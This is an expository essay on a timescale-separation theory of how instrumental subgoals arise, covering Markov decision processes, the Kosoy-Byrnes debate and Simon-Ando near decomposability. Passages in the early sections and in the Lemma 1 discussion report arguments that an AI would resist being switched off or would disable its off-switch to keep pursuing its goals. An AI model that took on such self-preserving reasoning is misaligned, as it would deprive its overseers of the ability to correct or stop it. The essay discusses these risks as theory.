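# Timescale Separation as an Account of Where Instrumental Goals Come From

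## What an account of instrumental goals has to explain

An instrumental goal, or subgoal, is a state that an agent pursues because it helps bring about something else the agent wants. A final goal is something the agent wants for its own sake. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine that chooses actions. There are several explanations of where instrumental goals come from. One, which the AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy has sketched, traces them to the different speeds at which parts of the world change. Others trace them to the way an agent plans, or to the number of futures that a situation leaves open.

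Most people file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, not for the sake of filing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives this example in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and suggests that filing taxes may be a fairly widespread instrumental goal in modern societies, even among people who otherwise want very different things.

An instrumental goal lasts only as long as it helps achieve another goal. If the tax office began to calculate and collect everything automatically, the taxpayer would no longer want to file, but would still have the same plans for the money. Bostrom argues that artificial agents will likewise routinely revise their subgoals as they learn, but usually have reason to protect their final goals from change, since a future self with other goals would stop working toward the present ones. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental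 for another. Many people seem to value their own survival for its own sake. A machine might not, but could still have reason to survive because it can often do more for its final goal if it still exists.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same instrumental goals. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve and protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. He called these tendencies "drives" because they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to his usual example, a machine whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play while it is off, so it should try to stay on. Bostrom stated the thesis more generally,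 arguing that many intelligent agents will probably pursue anything that raises the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list overlaps with Omohundro's and consists of self-preservation, stable final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist, whereas people do instrumentally useful things, such as their taxes, without any such urge.

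### Decision problems in mathematical form

Much of the precise work on the subject uses the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice that runs in steps. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a number called the reward, and moves to a new state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*). The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent came to be in *s*. If something in the past matters for the future, the description of the present state has to include it, so this is a requirement on how one describes the state more than on the world.

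A policy is a rule for acting. It gives, for every state, the probability of taking each action, π(*a* | *s*). The value of a state under a policy is the total reward an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

v(*s*) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here E stands for the average over chance, r₀ is the reward on the first step, and the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. A small γ makes an agent short-sighted. When the changes that matter are rare, it is often more convenient to drop the discount and use the average reward, which is the reward per step over a very long run:

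g = lim (1/T) · E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} ], as T grows without limit

Once somebody fixes the policy, there are no choices left, and the state simply wanders according to fixed probabilities P(*s′* | *s*). A stationary distribution is a set of probabilities μ over the states that this wandering leaves unchanged:

μ(*s′*) = Σ μ(*s*) P(*s′* | *s*), with the sum running over all states *s*

Suppose many agents follow the same policy, and the share of agents in each state stays the same even as individual agents move. These shares form a stationary distribution, μ. If every state is reachable from every other and the movement has no fixed rhythm (such as visiting even-numbered states only at even times), there is exactly one stationary distribution, and the shares approach it from any starting point. The average reward is then the sum of the rewards in each state, weighted by μ.

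Mixing time measures how long that approach takes. Roughly, it is the number of steps after which the starting point has almost stopped mattering, like the number of shuffles a pack of cards needs before nobody can exploit the original order. By the usual convention it is the first time *t* at which, for every starting state, the distribution lies within 1/4 of μ:

t_mix = min { t : max over *s* of ‖Pᵗ(*s*, ·) − μ‖ ≤ 1/4 }

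The bars denote the distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. The choice of 1/4 matters little, because after *k* mixing times the distance is at most 2⁻ᵏ.

An MDP represents a final goal as the reward but has no separate term for subgoals. Designers normally reward a chess program for winning and not for capturing pieces, since a program rewarded for captures might collect pieces and lose the game. If the trained program still contests the centre of the board, that behaviour came from something other than a reward for holding the centre.

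### The two valleys

We can work through this numerically with a small invented example. A traveller lives in a country of two valleys, A and B. Each valley has a field and a mountain pass, so there are four states. The traveller has the same two actions in every state, "work" and "head for the pass".

In each step, a traveller at a pass first has a 0.01 chance of crossing to the other valley's field. If she does not cross, or if she started the step in a field, she stays put with probability 0.5. Otherwise, her location is redrawn within the same valley, and she may end up where she already was. Under "work", the redraw gives the field with probability 0.9 and the pass with probability 0.1. Under "head for the pass", these probabilities are swapped.

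| | Field | Pass |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of crossing to the other valley, before anything else | none | 0.01 |
| Redraw under "work" | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Redraw under "head for the pass" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Reward for a step in valley A | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for a step in valley B | 3 | 0 |

The traveller wants the highest average reward. The rules of movement are the same in both valleys, and only the rewards in the fields differ. The crossing probability, ε, is only 0.01, while everything else happens on a scale of a few steps.

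A traveller who heads for the pass will sometimes end up in the field, and one who works all day will occasionally end up at the pass and might even cross it by accident. Standing at a pass earns nothing in either valley, so any reason she has to go there is instrumental.

### Three questions

The most basic question is why there are subgoals at all. A complete policy for the traveller lists one action for each of the four places, and we can write it down without the phrase "get to the pass". The same is true of any MDP with finitely many states. Yet people plan around exams and tax returns, and we naturally describe machines as having subgoals too. The reason might be that the agent has too little time to work out a separate answer for every state. It might also be that something in the world makes sensible behaviour fall into long stretches that each serve one purpose.

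A good answer to that would still leave open why the subgoals are these and not others. In a more detailed landscape, the traveller could aim for any of a thousand particular trees, and a theory should explain why the subgoal is the pass and not one of the trees.

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, distinguishes what it would be useful for an agent to have from what it would be rational for the agent to pursue. Gallow writes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he won't try to get it because he values the time it would take more than the money. He also imagines a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stopping to acquire more resources or better technology would only delay the milk. The traveller in valley A faces the same kind of choice. Being in valley B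 would be useful to her, but whether it is rational to head for the pass also depends on the pay she gives up while she waits there and on how small ε is.

An account of instrumental goals also has to explain why different agents share subgoals. Imagine a second traveller who doesn't care about wages but collects a flower that grows only in the field of valley B. If she starts in valley A, she has a use for the pass too. A collector whose flower grows only in valley A has no use for the pass until some accident carries her across. So the amount of sharing depends on which final goals we consider and where the agents are, and a theory of convergence has to account for both. Even a good theory would not let us predict an agent's actions in detail. Bostrom notes that we can predict that agents will pursue the shared instrumental values, but that a clever agent may do so in ways no one had thought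 of.

These questions call for different kinds of evidence, and an answer to one need not carry over to the rest. Omohundro and Bostrom were mainly concerned with why agents with different final goals would share subgoals. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, so the agents in his argument look for means to their ends from the outset. That is a fair assumption for his purpose, but it takes the existence of subgoals as given. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) traces convergence to the structure of MDPs and calls an action instrumental when it helps achieve an objective. A single action can meet that definition, so the paper's theorems apply even if behaviour does not divide into subgoals.

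### Three senses of having a goal

"The agent has a goal" can mean at least three things, and disputes about subgoals often depend on which one someone means. For example, three travellers in valley A might behave identically, each heading for the pass at every step.

A person might carry a note with the word "pass" on it and consult it whenever she has to choose. The note is an explicit goal representation, which is a part of an agent that stands for a goal and that the agent's decision procedure consults.

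Another has no such note, but a researcher who records her internal activity finds a pattern that occurs when she is heading for the pass. The researcher can use it to read her goal before she gets there. This doesn't show that her decision procedure uses the pattern, since a pattern can accompany a choice without helping to produce it.

The last traveller follows the bare list of four entries. An observer who watched her for a while would say that she is trying to reach the pass, and this description would predict her movements well. But "reach the pass" is the observer's phrase. If he examined her internal workings, he would find the list, but he could have learned as much by watching her patiently.

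The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a well-known example of a goal in this last sense. A designer of chess programs complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing that queen around the board. But nothing in the program amounted to an instruction to do this, and the habit resulted from many other computations together. Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, takes Dennett's position to be that beliefs and desires need not be internal states that help cause behaviour. Someone who accepts this can say that the list-following traveller wants to reach the pass, and mean it literally.

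Other writers ask for more. Bostrom remarks that motivations may need to be functionally integrated with an agent's decision processes for the agent to "have" them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, allows that designers may at first leave a system's goals implicit in an algorithm, but he expects a capable system to make them explicit. A system that can foresee its own future modifications will want later versions to serve its present goals, so it has reason to state those goals clearly. This argument concerns final goals in systems that can modify themselves. It gives much weaker support to the idea that subgoals will be explicit, because an agent has no comparable reason to keep a subgoal that is no longer useful.

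The three travellers behave identically in the original valleys by construction, so observing them there is not enough to tell them apart. Recording their internals may show that one of them carries information about her destination, but not whether she uses it. Interventions are more informative. Changing one entry in the list alters what the list-follower does in only one place, whereas replacing "pass" with "field" on the first traveller's note changes her choices in both.

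## The proposal and the dispute it came from

Kosoy's account of subgoals began as a reply in an argument about whether anyone could prove that a powerful learning machine will behave well. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works largely from theories of how the brain learns, had posted "Research agenda update", a plan for his upcoming work, on the forum LessWrong. LessWrong's *Research Agendas*, an index of such plans, dates the post to 6 August 2021.

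Byrnes expected an advanced AI to learn its model of the world from scratch, by finding patterns in its sensory input and then patterns among those patterns. He thought this posed a problem for schemes in which an AI learns what people want by watching them, including one that Kosoy had proposed in 2018. A robot watching somebody soak lentils would have no label for what the cook was trying to do. Kosoy suggested having specific channels through which human actions enter the system, such as a person's Facebook posts. Byrnes pictured a keyboard instead, with every keystroke automatically counting as a deliberate action, and agreed that this seemed to avoid the problem of labels. They then discussed how a machine could learn anything that people don't already know.

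### Lemma 1

Byrnes asked what it would take for an AI to invent the concept of information entropy in a world where no human had thought of it. He suspected that the AI would have to decide what to think about next, try out different formalisations and plan its own investigation. The same sort of planning could lead it to think that it would learn more if nobody could switch it off.

Kosoy's approach was to look for learning algorithms with a mathematical guarantee, such as a regret bound. Regret is the reward that an agent loses, compared with the best policy, because it doesn't know its environment in advance. If *g\** is the best average reward that any policy can earn in the true environment, the regret after T steps is

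Reg(T) = T·*g\** − E[ r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1} ]

Under a useful regret bound, Reg(T) grows more slowly than T in every environment of some class, so the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. A traveller who doesn't know which valley pays better will lose some wages while she finds out, and the bound limits how much she loses.

Byrnes could see how this might serve as a safety argument. An algorithm with a good enough regret bound won't seize control of its off-switch if doing so would score very badly on the objective. But he doubted that anyone would ever prove such a bound for a human-level learner, and pointed out that nobody has one for the brain or for AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Kosoy answered that the lack of a proof today is no evidence that none exists. She argued that brains and deep learning show that powerful learning algorithms are possible. No algorithm can learn everything,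 so there must be some class of environments that these algorithms are good at, and she thought their great generality suggested that the class has a simple description.

Byrnes then predicted that a proof, if one ever appeared, would apply only to algorithms full of features designed to solve the alignment problem. It would also have a large subsection headed "Lemma 1: This learning algorithm will be aligned", because the learner would itself be something like an agent. If such a learner isn't trying to do well on the objective, it probably won't, so the proof would have to establish what it is trying to do. Once somebody had proved Lemma 1, the performance guarantee would hardly matter, because the alignment problem would already be solved.

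Kosoy found this circular because she couldn't see what Lemma 1 could be if not a performance guarantee itself. If "aligned" just means that the algorithm does well on its objective, then Lemma 1 restates the theorem, and saying that the proof must pass through it tells us nothing.

Byrnes replied by stating the lemma in terms of the learner's goals rather than its performance. He described a learner that builds a world-model, flags some of the items in it as goals, and makes plans to advance them. This learner is aligned if the flagged items match the objective about as closely as anything in its world-model could, and if they keep matching it as the model improves. He allowed that this might be equivalent to a statement about performance, but even when two statements are equivalent, the only practical way to prove one can be to prove the other first. He expected the proof to start from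 alignment, because he thought only special design features could secure it and nobody could show that these features work without reasoning directly about goals.

This removes the circularity, but the argument now covers only learners that have something to flag. The traveller who carries a note has an explicit goal representation, and it might be wrong: "field" might be written on the note where "pass" should be. Any proof that she earns a good wage has to account for what is written there. The traveller who follows a bare list of actions has no note, and although her list might be bad, a proof can compare its average reward with the best possible without specifying her goal.

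### The tree

Kosoy's next reply described a way for instrumental goals to arise without any flags. It was only five sentences long, with a footnote.

She began with an MDP whose states are the leaves of a rooted tree. In the two-valley example, the root is the whole country, which branches into valley A and valley B. Each valley has two leaves, a field and a pass. The traveller is always at one of these four leaves, and "valley A" is a name for a group of two.

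Moves between leaves whose branches split near the root have to be slower than moves between leaves whose branches split later. The field and pass of valley A split at the last fork, while the pass of A and the field of B split at the root. Within a valley, where the traveller started hardly matters after a few steps. Crossing to the other valley takes far longer, more than a hundred steps on average even if she always heads for the pass. This is timescale separation, the condition in which some parts of a system nearly settle before others change noticeably. It makes each valley a metastate, a group of states that she moves around in quickly and leaves only slowly. The requirement rules out most ways of drawing the tree. If we put the two fields on one branch and the two passes on the other, the quick moves between field and pass would be between branches that split at the root, which would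 violate the requirement. We could also add levels above the valleys, such as several countries with borders that she crosses once in a hundred thousand steps.

The central claim is that settled behaviour inside a metastate works as a single action one level up. Each valley contains a small decision problem, which Kosoy calls the inner MDP. Every policy for it soon leads to a quasi-stationary distribution, in which the probability of finding the traveller at each place in the valley stays constant as long as she hasn't left. If she works, she spends about a tenth of her time at the pass and crosses roughly once in a thousand steps. If she heads for the pass, she spends about nine tenths of her time there and crosses roughly nine times as often. To someone who records only which valley she is in, she appears to choose between staying and trying to leave. "Getting to the pass" is a name for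 the second choice. Her policy doesn't have to contain that phrase, as long as it lists the same action for both places in valley A.

We can also see why the subgoal would be the pass and not one of a thousand trees. If her choice of tree affects neither her wages nor her chance of crossing, the habit of standing under one tree is the same action at the slow level as the habit of standing under another.

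Kosoy wrote that these distributions "effectively" function as actions. The qualification is needed because a pattern of behaviour takes a few steps to settle, and the traveller could abandon it halfway. The description is accurate only when settling takes much less time than leaving.

Kosoy also thought that, under some assumptions, an agent could control such an MDP in time much lower than polynomial in the total number of states. A tree with twenty levels of two-way forks has 1,048,576 leaves, and a method that handles every state separately needs at least that many operations. If the work depended on the number of levels instead, it might only require solving a small problem twenty times. An algorithm that fast wouldn't have time to write down an action for each state, so it would have to return a compact rule that gives the action when the agent needs it. The two-valley example has only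 four states, so a faster algorithm would save almost no computation there.

The footnote gives an example of assumptions that might be enough. The first is that every fork in the tree has the structure of one of a small set of MDPs, so one analysis can serve many places. In our two valleys, only the wages would need separate treatment. The second is that the algorithm receives a mapping from the possible distributions in each child MDP to the actions of its parent. By mixing her two actions, the traveller can spend any share of her time at the pass from about 0.1 to about 0.9, and the mapping would turn each share into a slow-level action with its own chance of crossing. The mapping has to be compatible with the true transition probabilities, so it can't give a quicker crossing than the pass allows. This is a lot to assume, because the mapping already specifies what each kind of daily life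 achieves in the long run, which an agent in an unfamiliar country would have to work out.

On learning, Kosoy said only that she hoped this type of hypothesis could be learned efficiently. The traveller would have to discover from experience that the four places form two valleys, and how often each way of living takes her from one valley to the other. In five thousand steps spent working, she would cross about five times.

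Kosoy finished by saying that she didn't think any of this would need a lemma about the algorithm picking "aligned" goals. Byrnes replied that he was still thinking about it, and they didn't settle the matter. In December 2025, Byrnes wrote in *My AGI safety research* that the main threat he works on was the same as in 2019, so the exchange does not seem to have changed his view of the danger.

### Compositional polytope-MDPs

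The idea returned two years later as part of Kosoy's plan for a general mathematical theory of agents, set out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). The theory lacks a suitable prior, meaning the probabilities that an agent gives to hypotheses about the world before it has seen any evidence. Kosoy wants a prior that favours simple hypotheses and is rich enough to describe the real world. The prior should also let an agent find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis in feasible time, and learn which hypothesis is true with a good regret bound, at least where no mistake is irreversible.

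These demands are hard to meet together. A hundred objects with ten possible conditions each have 10¹⁰⁰ joint states, so no agent can represent the world as a list of states. Computer programs can describe such a world briefly, but some take enormous amounts of time to run or never halt. Kosoy therefore looks for a "frugal" language, in which descriptions are short and planning takes little computation.

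Compositional polytope-MDPs are one candidate. The language has two operations. The simpler one is a union of parts that run asynchronously and don't interact. For example, ten separate countries, each with its own traveller and pair of valleys, have 4¹⁰ joint states, again 1,048,576, but we can describe them country by country with only forty. If the total reward is the sum of the travellers' wages, the best plan for the whole combines the best plans for each country. The other operation is time hierarchy, which puts fast processes inside slower ones, as the tree does. Kosoy doesn't explain the name "polytope" in this entry. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and the name probably refers to the range of long-run behaviours open to an agent, which for a traveller inside one valley is the line segment from 0.1 to 0.9.

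Kosoy claims that the optimal policy can be computed in time polynomial in the length of the description, which can be far smaller than the number of states, and that the time hierarchy offers a natural formalisation of "instrumental values". Her entry consists of three sentences and a list of further work, with no formal definition of the language and no proof. It leaves open how large the gap between timescales must be, whether the policy is optimal exactly or only in the limit of a very large gap, and which mathematical quantity is the instrumental value. The further work includes proving regret bounds, first for any algorithm and then for efficient ones, so the 2021 hope that agents could learn such hierarchies efficiently had not yet been proved in 2023. She also lists two other candidate languages and says that the right answer may combine several.

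Kosoy has since posted lectures on the agenda, which she gave to her students in the winter 2024 cohort of the MATS training programme, and a master's thesis that analyses regret in a kind of bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent repeatedly chooses among the same options and its choices don't change its state, so it has no hierarchy of fast and slow states to learn.

Other research on building large MDPs out of small ones has different aims. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) drops reward and computes behaviour that maximises the probability of completing a goal without violating constraints. Its equations take the goal as an input, whereas Kosoy wants to derive subgoals from the structure of the world. *Categorical Semantics of Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Bakirtzis,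 Savvas and Topcu, 2025) uses category theory to study when models of tasks fit together. Neither paper is about Kosoy's language, and the polynomial-time claim for that language still needs a published argument that others can check.

### What becomes of the lemma

If the agent already has the tree, the small MDPs and the mapping, planning is a calculation. A proof that this calculation gives a nearly optimal policy could start at the bottom of the tree, showing that the calculated list of settled behaviours for each valley, with their rewards and chances of crossing, is accurate to within a small error. It would then show that choosing well from these lists gives a nearly optimal policy one level up, and continue to the root, checking that the errors stay small as they accumulate. The proof would imply that the traveller is right to head for the pass, but it wouldn't use that as a step.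 If such a proof works, Kosoy is right about this case. Byrnes's definition of alignment doesn't apply here, because the algorithm never marks anything as a goal.

Byrnes was talking about learning, though, and the tree has to come from somewhere. Kosoy draws a similar line herself in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, when discussing PreDCA, her proposed scheme for making an AI act on its user's values. She divides the AI's work into learning models of the world and using those models to compute a policy. She is worried about mesa-optimizers, which are optimizers with their own objectives that arise inside a larger system. She suspects that they can come only from the learned models, because computing a policy involves only control. By this reasoning, her reply to Byrnes deals with the safer part of the AI's work. She adds in a footnote that modern deep reinforcement learning may have no clear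 line between learning and control. This is awkward for her side of the argument, because *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers it plausible that deep learning systems such as transformers already learn according to a frugal prior of the kind she is looking for.

A reader of the shortform raised nearly the same worry as Byrnes, that an optimiser might be hidden in the heuristics an AI uses to update its hypotheses. Kosoy answered that instead of such heuristics, the AI would use an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges to the correct hypothesis with high probability. As examples of learners with such proofs, she gave support vector machines, a standard classification method, and certain algorithms for small MDPs. These examples show that convergence can be proved without reference to goals, but none of them plans its own investigations, the feature that led Byrnes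 to expect Lemma 1.

Much therefore depends on whether an efficient learner of hierarchies would have to plan in this way. A puzzle in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that it might. In our setting, the puzzle would be a gate at the pass that opens only to a code of twenty binary digits and sends the traveller back to the first digit after a wrong code. This takes one line to describe, and a traveller who knows the code gets through in twenty steps. One who doesn't will try about half a million codes on average, and no learning algorithm can do better without clues. So an environment can be easy to describe and control but still slow to learn. Real environments often contain clues, but a learner has to look for them, and Byrnes would say that looking for them well is already a kind of goal-directed planning. Nobody has shown whether a fixed exploration routine is enough for the hierarchies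 that matter. If one is, Lemma 1 would be unnecessary for learning too.

Irreversible mistakes, which Kosoy calls traps, are a further obstacle. Suppose that in one possible world action X leads for ever to a reward of 1 per step and action Y to nothing, and that in another world the rewards are swapped. A learner that can't tell the worlds apart will have regret that grows in proportion to T in at least one of them, whatever rule it uses, so no useful regret bound can cover both. Our two valleys avoid the problem because the traveller can always come back. Disabling an off-switch might not be reversible, so a regret bound for hierarchies without traps would not yet rule out the behaviour that worried Byrnes.

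## Nearly decomposable systems: why fast parts settle first

Kosoy's tree relies on each valley settling down long before much happens between valleys. The social scientists Ando and Simon (1961) worked out the mathematics of this sixty years before her post, in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*. They studied systems that would split into independent groups if their weakest links disappeared. Such systems are called nearly decomposable, meaning that their parts interact strongly within groups and weakly between groups.

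Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, explained the idea with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first the temperature varies widely from cubicle to cubicle. Several hours later, the cubicles in any one room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a good deal. Several days later, the whole building is at nearly one temperature. Once the cubicles in each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to track the remaining changes.

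Simon summed up the theory in two propositions. In the short run, each group behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, each group depends on the others only in aggregate. For example, a room's temperature eventually depends on the average temperature next door, not on which cubicle there was once the warmest.

### Two clusters of eigenvalues

Under a fixed policy, an MDP becomes what mathematicians call a Markov chain. If the traveller always works, her chain has these probabilities, with a row for where she is and a column for where she goes next:

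| | Field A | Pass A | Field B | Pass B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass A | 0.4455 | 0.5445 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Field B | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Pass B | 0.01 | 0 | 0.4455 | 0.5445 |

We can write this matrix as

P = P\* + εC

where P\* describes two valleys with no way between them. It is block-diagonal, meaning that all its non-zero entries lie in separate squares along the diagonal, one for each valley. Both squares have the rows (0.95, 0.05) and (0.45, 0.55). The matrix C contains the coupling. Its row for pass A is (−0.45, −0.55, 1, 0), because any probability that goes to crossing has to come from the moves within valley A. Here ε is 0.01.

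An eigenvalue of such a matrix is a factor by which some departure from the stationary distribution shrinks at each step. When the valleys are cut off from each other, each square has the eigenvalues 1 and 0.5. The 0.5 applies to disturbances inside a valley, so if too many travellers are at the pass, half the excess disappears at each step. The 1 applies to the number of travellers in the valley, which can't change while nobody crosses.

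With crossings allowed, the four eigenvalues are 1, 0.99801, 0.4965 and 0.4945. The lower two have barely changed, so a disturbance inside a valley still roughly halves at each step. One of the two eigenvalues that were 1 has fallen to 0.99801, and it determines how fast the imbalance between the valleys shrinks. That imbalance takes about 350 steps to halve and about 500 to fall to 37 per cent of its original size.

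The same thing happens with more groups. If N groups have no links between them and each mixes well internally, N eigenvalues equal 1. Weak links that make every group reachable leave one of these at exactly 1 and move the others slightly below it, by amounts roughly proportional to ε. The rest stay well below 1. After *t* steps the transition probabilities are

Pᵗ = Z₁ + (a sum of λᵗZ over the slow λ, just below 1) + (a sum of λᵗZ over the fast λ, well below 1)

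where each Z is a fixed matrix and every row of Z₁ is the stationary distribution. The fast terms die out first because λᵗ shrinks much sooner when λ is 0.5 than when it is 0.998.

Suppose that a thousand travellers start at the pass of valley A and always work. On average, they spread out as follows:

| Steps | Travellers at either pass | Travellers in valley A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
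| 2 | 319 | 985 |
| 10 | 100 | 973 |
| 100 | 99 | 895 |
| 500 | 99 | 678 |
| 3,000 | 99 | 501 |

In *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*, Shpak, Stadler and colleagues divide this process into four stages. At first the travellers spread out within the valley. By about the tenth step they have reached a local equilibrium, with a tenth of them at a pass, though nearly all are still in valley A. Their numbers then slowly even out between the valleys, while the proportions within each valley stay almost the same. Finally, the whole country reaches its stationary distribution. Ando and Simon proved that for any chosen margin of error, a small enough ε guarantees a period in which the groups match isolated groups that have settled, to within that margin.

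Hartfiel's *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* (1996) describes the result through the rows of Pᵗ. Within each diagonal square, the rows soon become nearly identical, so it no longer matters where in the valley a traveller began. Much later, the rows of the whole matrix become nearly identical, and the valley she began in stops mattering too.

### The smaller chain and its error

Once the groups have settled, we can treat each one as a single state. The chance of moving from group I to group J is then an average over the places in I, weighted by the settled shares v:

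P̂(I, J) = Σ v(*i*) P(*i*, *j*), with the sum running over all *i* in I and *j* in J

For a settled worker, the chance of leaving the valley is 0.001 per step, as before. The smaller chain has two states, A and B, and its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.998. The second is close to the full chain's slow eigenvalue, 0.99801. We could get slightly closer by conditioning the shares on her not having left the valley.

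Courtois (1975) analysed the accuracy of this kind of approximation in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*. Truffet (1997), in *Near Complete Decomposability*, describes the error as of order ε, so making the links ten times weaker makes the error about ten times smaller. In the valleys, the approximation puts exactly 0.1 of all travellers at a pass in the long run. The true share is 0.0989 when ε is 0.01 and 0.0999 when ε is 0.001.

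Courtois found that the accuracy also depends on how strongly each group is connected internally. Weak links between groups are not enough if a group is itself divided by equally weak links. Suppose that a river divided valley A and the traveller crossed it only once in a thousand steps. She would often leave the valley before settling into it, so a single entry for "valley A" would be misleading even though ε was still 0.01.

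A standard test case from Courtois has eight states in three groups, and the chance of leaving a group is at most 0.001 per step. Dayar and Stewart's *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains* gives the exact long-run probabilities of the groups as 0.22253, 0.27747 and 0.5. The smaller chain gives 0.2225, 0.2775 and 0.5.

Guaranteeing such accuracy without solving the full chain is harder. Dayar and Stewart's bounds are quick to compute, but in this test case they place the probability of the first group only between 0.161 and 0.369. Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, instead limit how much error each step can add. For travellers who start settled in valley A, this method limits the total error across all four places to 0.0011 per step, or 0.55 after 500 steps. The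 actual error by then is about 0.004. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) shows that near decomposability does not by itself allow a better general bound, because the error in some nearly decomposable chains is as large as the existing bound allows.

All of this assumes that the transition probabilities are known. *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains* (G. W. Stewart, 1990) found that mistakes in them can do much more damage. If the chance of crossing from the pass of B were really 0.005 and not 0.01, travellers would leave B half as often as they leave A. In the long run, about two thirds of them would be in B instead of half, though the proportions inside each valley would hardly change. This is a problem for an agent that has to learn its world, because the slow level depends on the events it sees least often.

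Near decomposability is different from exact lumpability. A chain is exactly lumpable if every state in a group has the same total chance of moving to each of the other groups. The smaller chain is then exact at all times, even if moves between groups are fast. Dayar and Stewart expect only a small percentage of chains in real applications to meet this condition. The two valleys don't meet it, since the chance of leaving is 0.01 at a pass and zero in a field.

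If we group the two fields together and the two passes together, however, the chain is exactly lumpable. From either field, the chance of being at a pass on the next step is 0.05, and from either pass, the chance of being in a field is 0.4555. We can therefore predict the chance of being in a field or at a pass exactly, without knowing which valley the chain is in. But Kosoy's tree rules out this grouping because the grouping has no slow level. It also combines a field with a reward of 1 and a field with a reward of 3. Kosoy's proposal needs groups that the chain stays in for a long time, and a small error in describing such groups does less harm than choosing groups that the chain leaves quickly.

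### The watchmakers

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature, and he used a parable to explain why. Hora and Tempus both make watches with a thousand parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on.

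Simon estimated that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to finish a watch if the chance of an interruption is 0.01 for each part added. This is too high, because he counted each of Hora's attempts as about five parts' work, though most of them run to the full ten. An exact calculation gives about two thousand. Hora's advantage depends heavily on how often they are interrupted. With a chance of 0.001 per part, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long.

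Simon applied the argument to evolution. Complex forms can arise from simple ones by chance, but they will arise much sooner if there are stable forms in between. So among possible complex forms, "hierarchies are the ones that have the time to evolve". By a hierarchy, he meant a system made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, whether or not any part gives orders to another. He didn't take the parable's numbers seriously as estimates for biology.

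The parable gives a reason for complex things to have stable parts, but near decomposability also requires those parts to interact weakly once they are together. Hora's finished watch doesn't meet that requirement, because its gears drive each other as tightly as those in Tempus's watch.

Simon's argument from chemistry is better. Atoms can form only a limited number of strong bonds, and once they have used these up within molecules, only weaker forces remain to hold one molecule to another. He gives typical energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole for the covalent bonds inside molecules and about 10 for the hydrogen bonds that can form between them. Molecules also vibrate at much lower frequencies than the electrons in their atoms, and nuclear processes have higher frequencies still.

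Simon saw a similar limit in social life, because a person can hold only one conversation at a time and can't be friends with large numbers of people. But he noted an exception in the economy, where consumption has strong links to most other sectors. The blog post *Complex systems* (2011) adds labour unions and business lobbies as exceptions, because they influence governments without being contained in them. A lobby might affect both a government's policies and a healthcare system's business strategy, so it has no single place on a tree.

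Simon himself raised the most serious difficulty. Complex systems that are not hierarchical may largely escape our notice, because following all their interactions would take more memory and calculation than we have. He did not try to settle whether we can understand the world because it is hierarchical, or whether it looks hierarchical because we miss the parts that are not, but he thought the evolutionary argument made the first explanation at least half the truth.

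The objection is weaker in chemistry, where chemists can measure bond energies and frequencies without first deciding how to group the atoms, than in the social sciences, where investigators usually start with departments, firms or nations. A fairer test would be to record the movements between individual states and look for a gap in the eigenvalues before drawing any boundaries, though someone would still have to choose which states to record.

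Shpak and colleagues tested mathematically whether one natural system, an evolving population, has separate fast and slow levels. They pictured genetic types as points in a landscape with well-adapted types on its peaks, and expected populations to settle around nearby peaks long before they spread across the whole landscape. Under point mutation, where genes change one at a time, a wide range of landscapes had this separation of speeds if mutation was rare enough. Recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, made the separation difficult to achieve. So whether a set of genetic types has a slow level can depend on the kind of inheritance.

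So there is good evidence that many nearly decomposable systems exist, but much weaker evidence that most of the world is nearly decomposable. The doubt about observers also affects Kosoy's explanation. If people find hierarchies partly because they can't follow anything else, an agent with limited memory might divide up its world for the same reason. Some of its subgoals would then come from its own limits rather than from the different speeds of things around it.

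### Levels without goals

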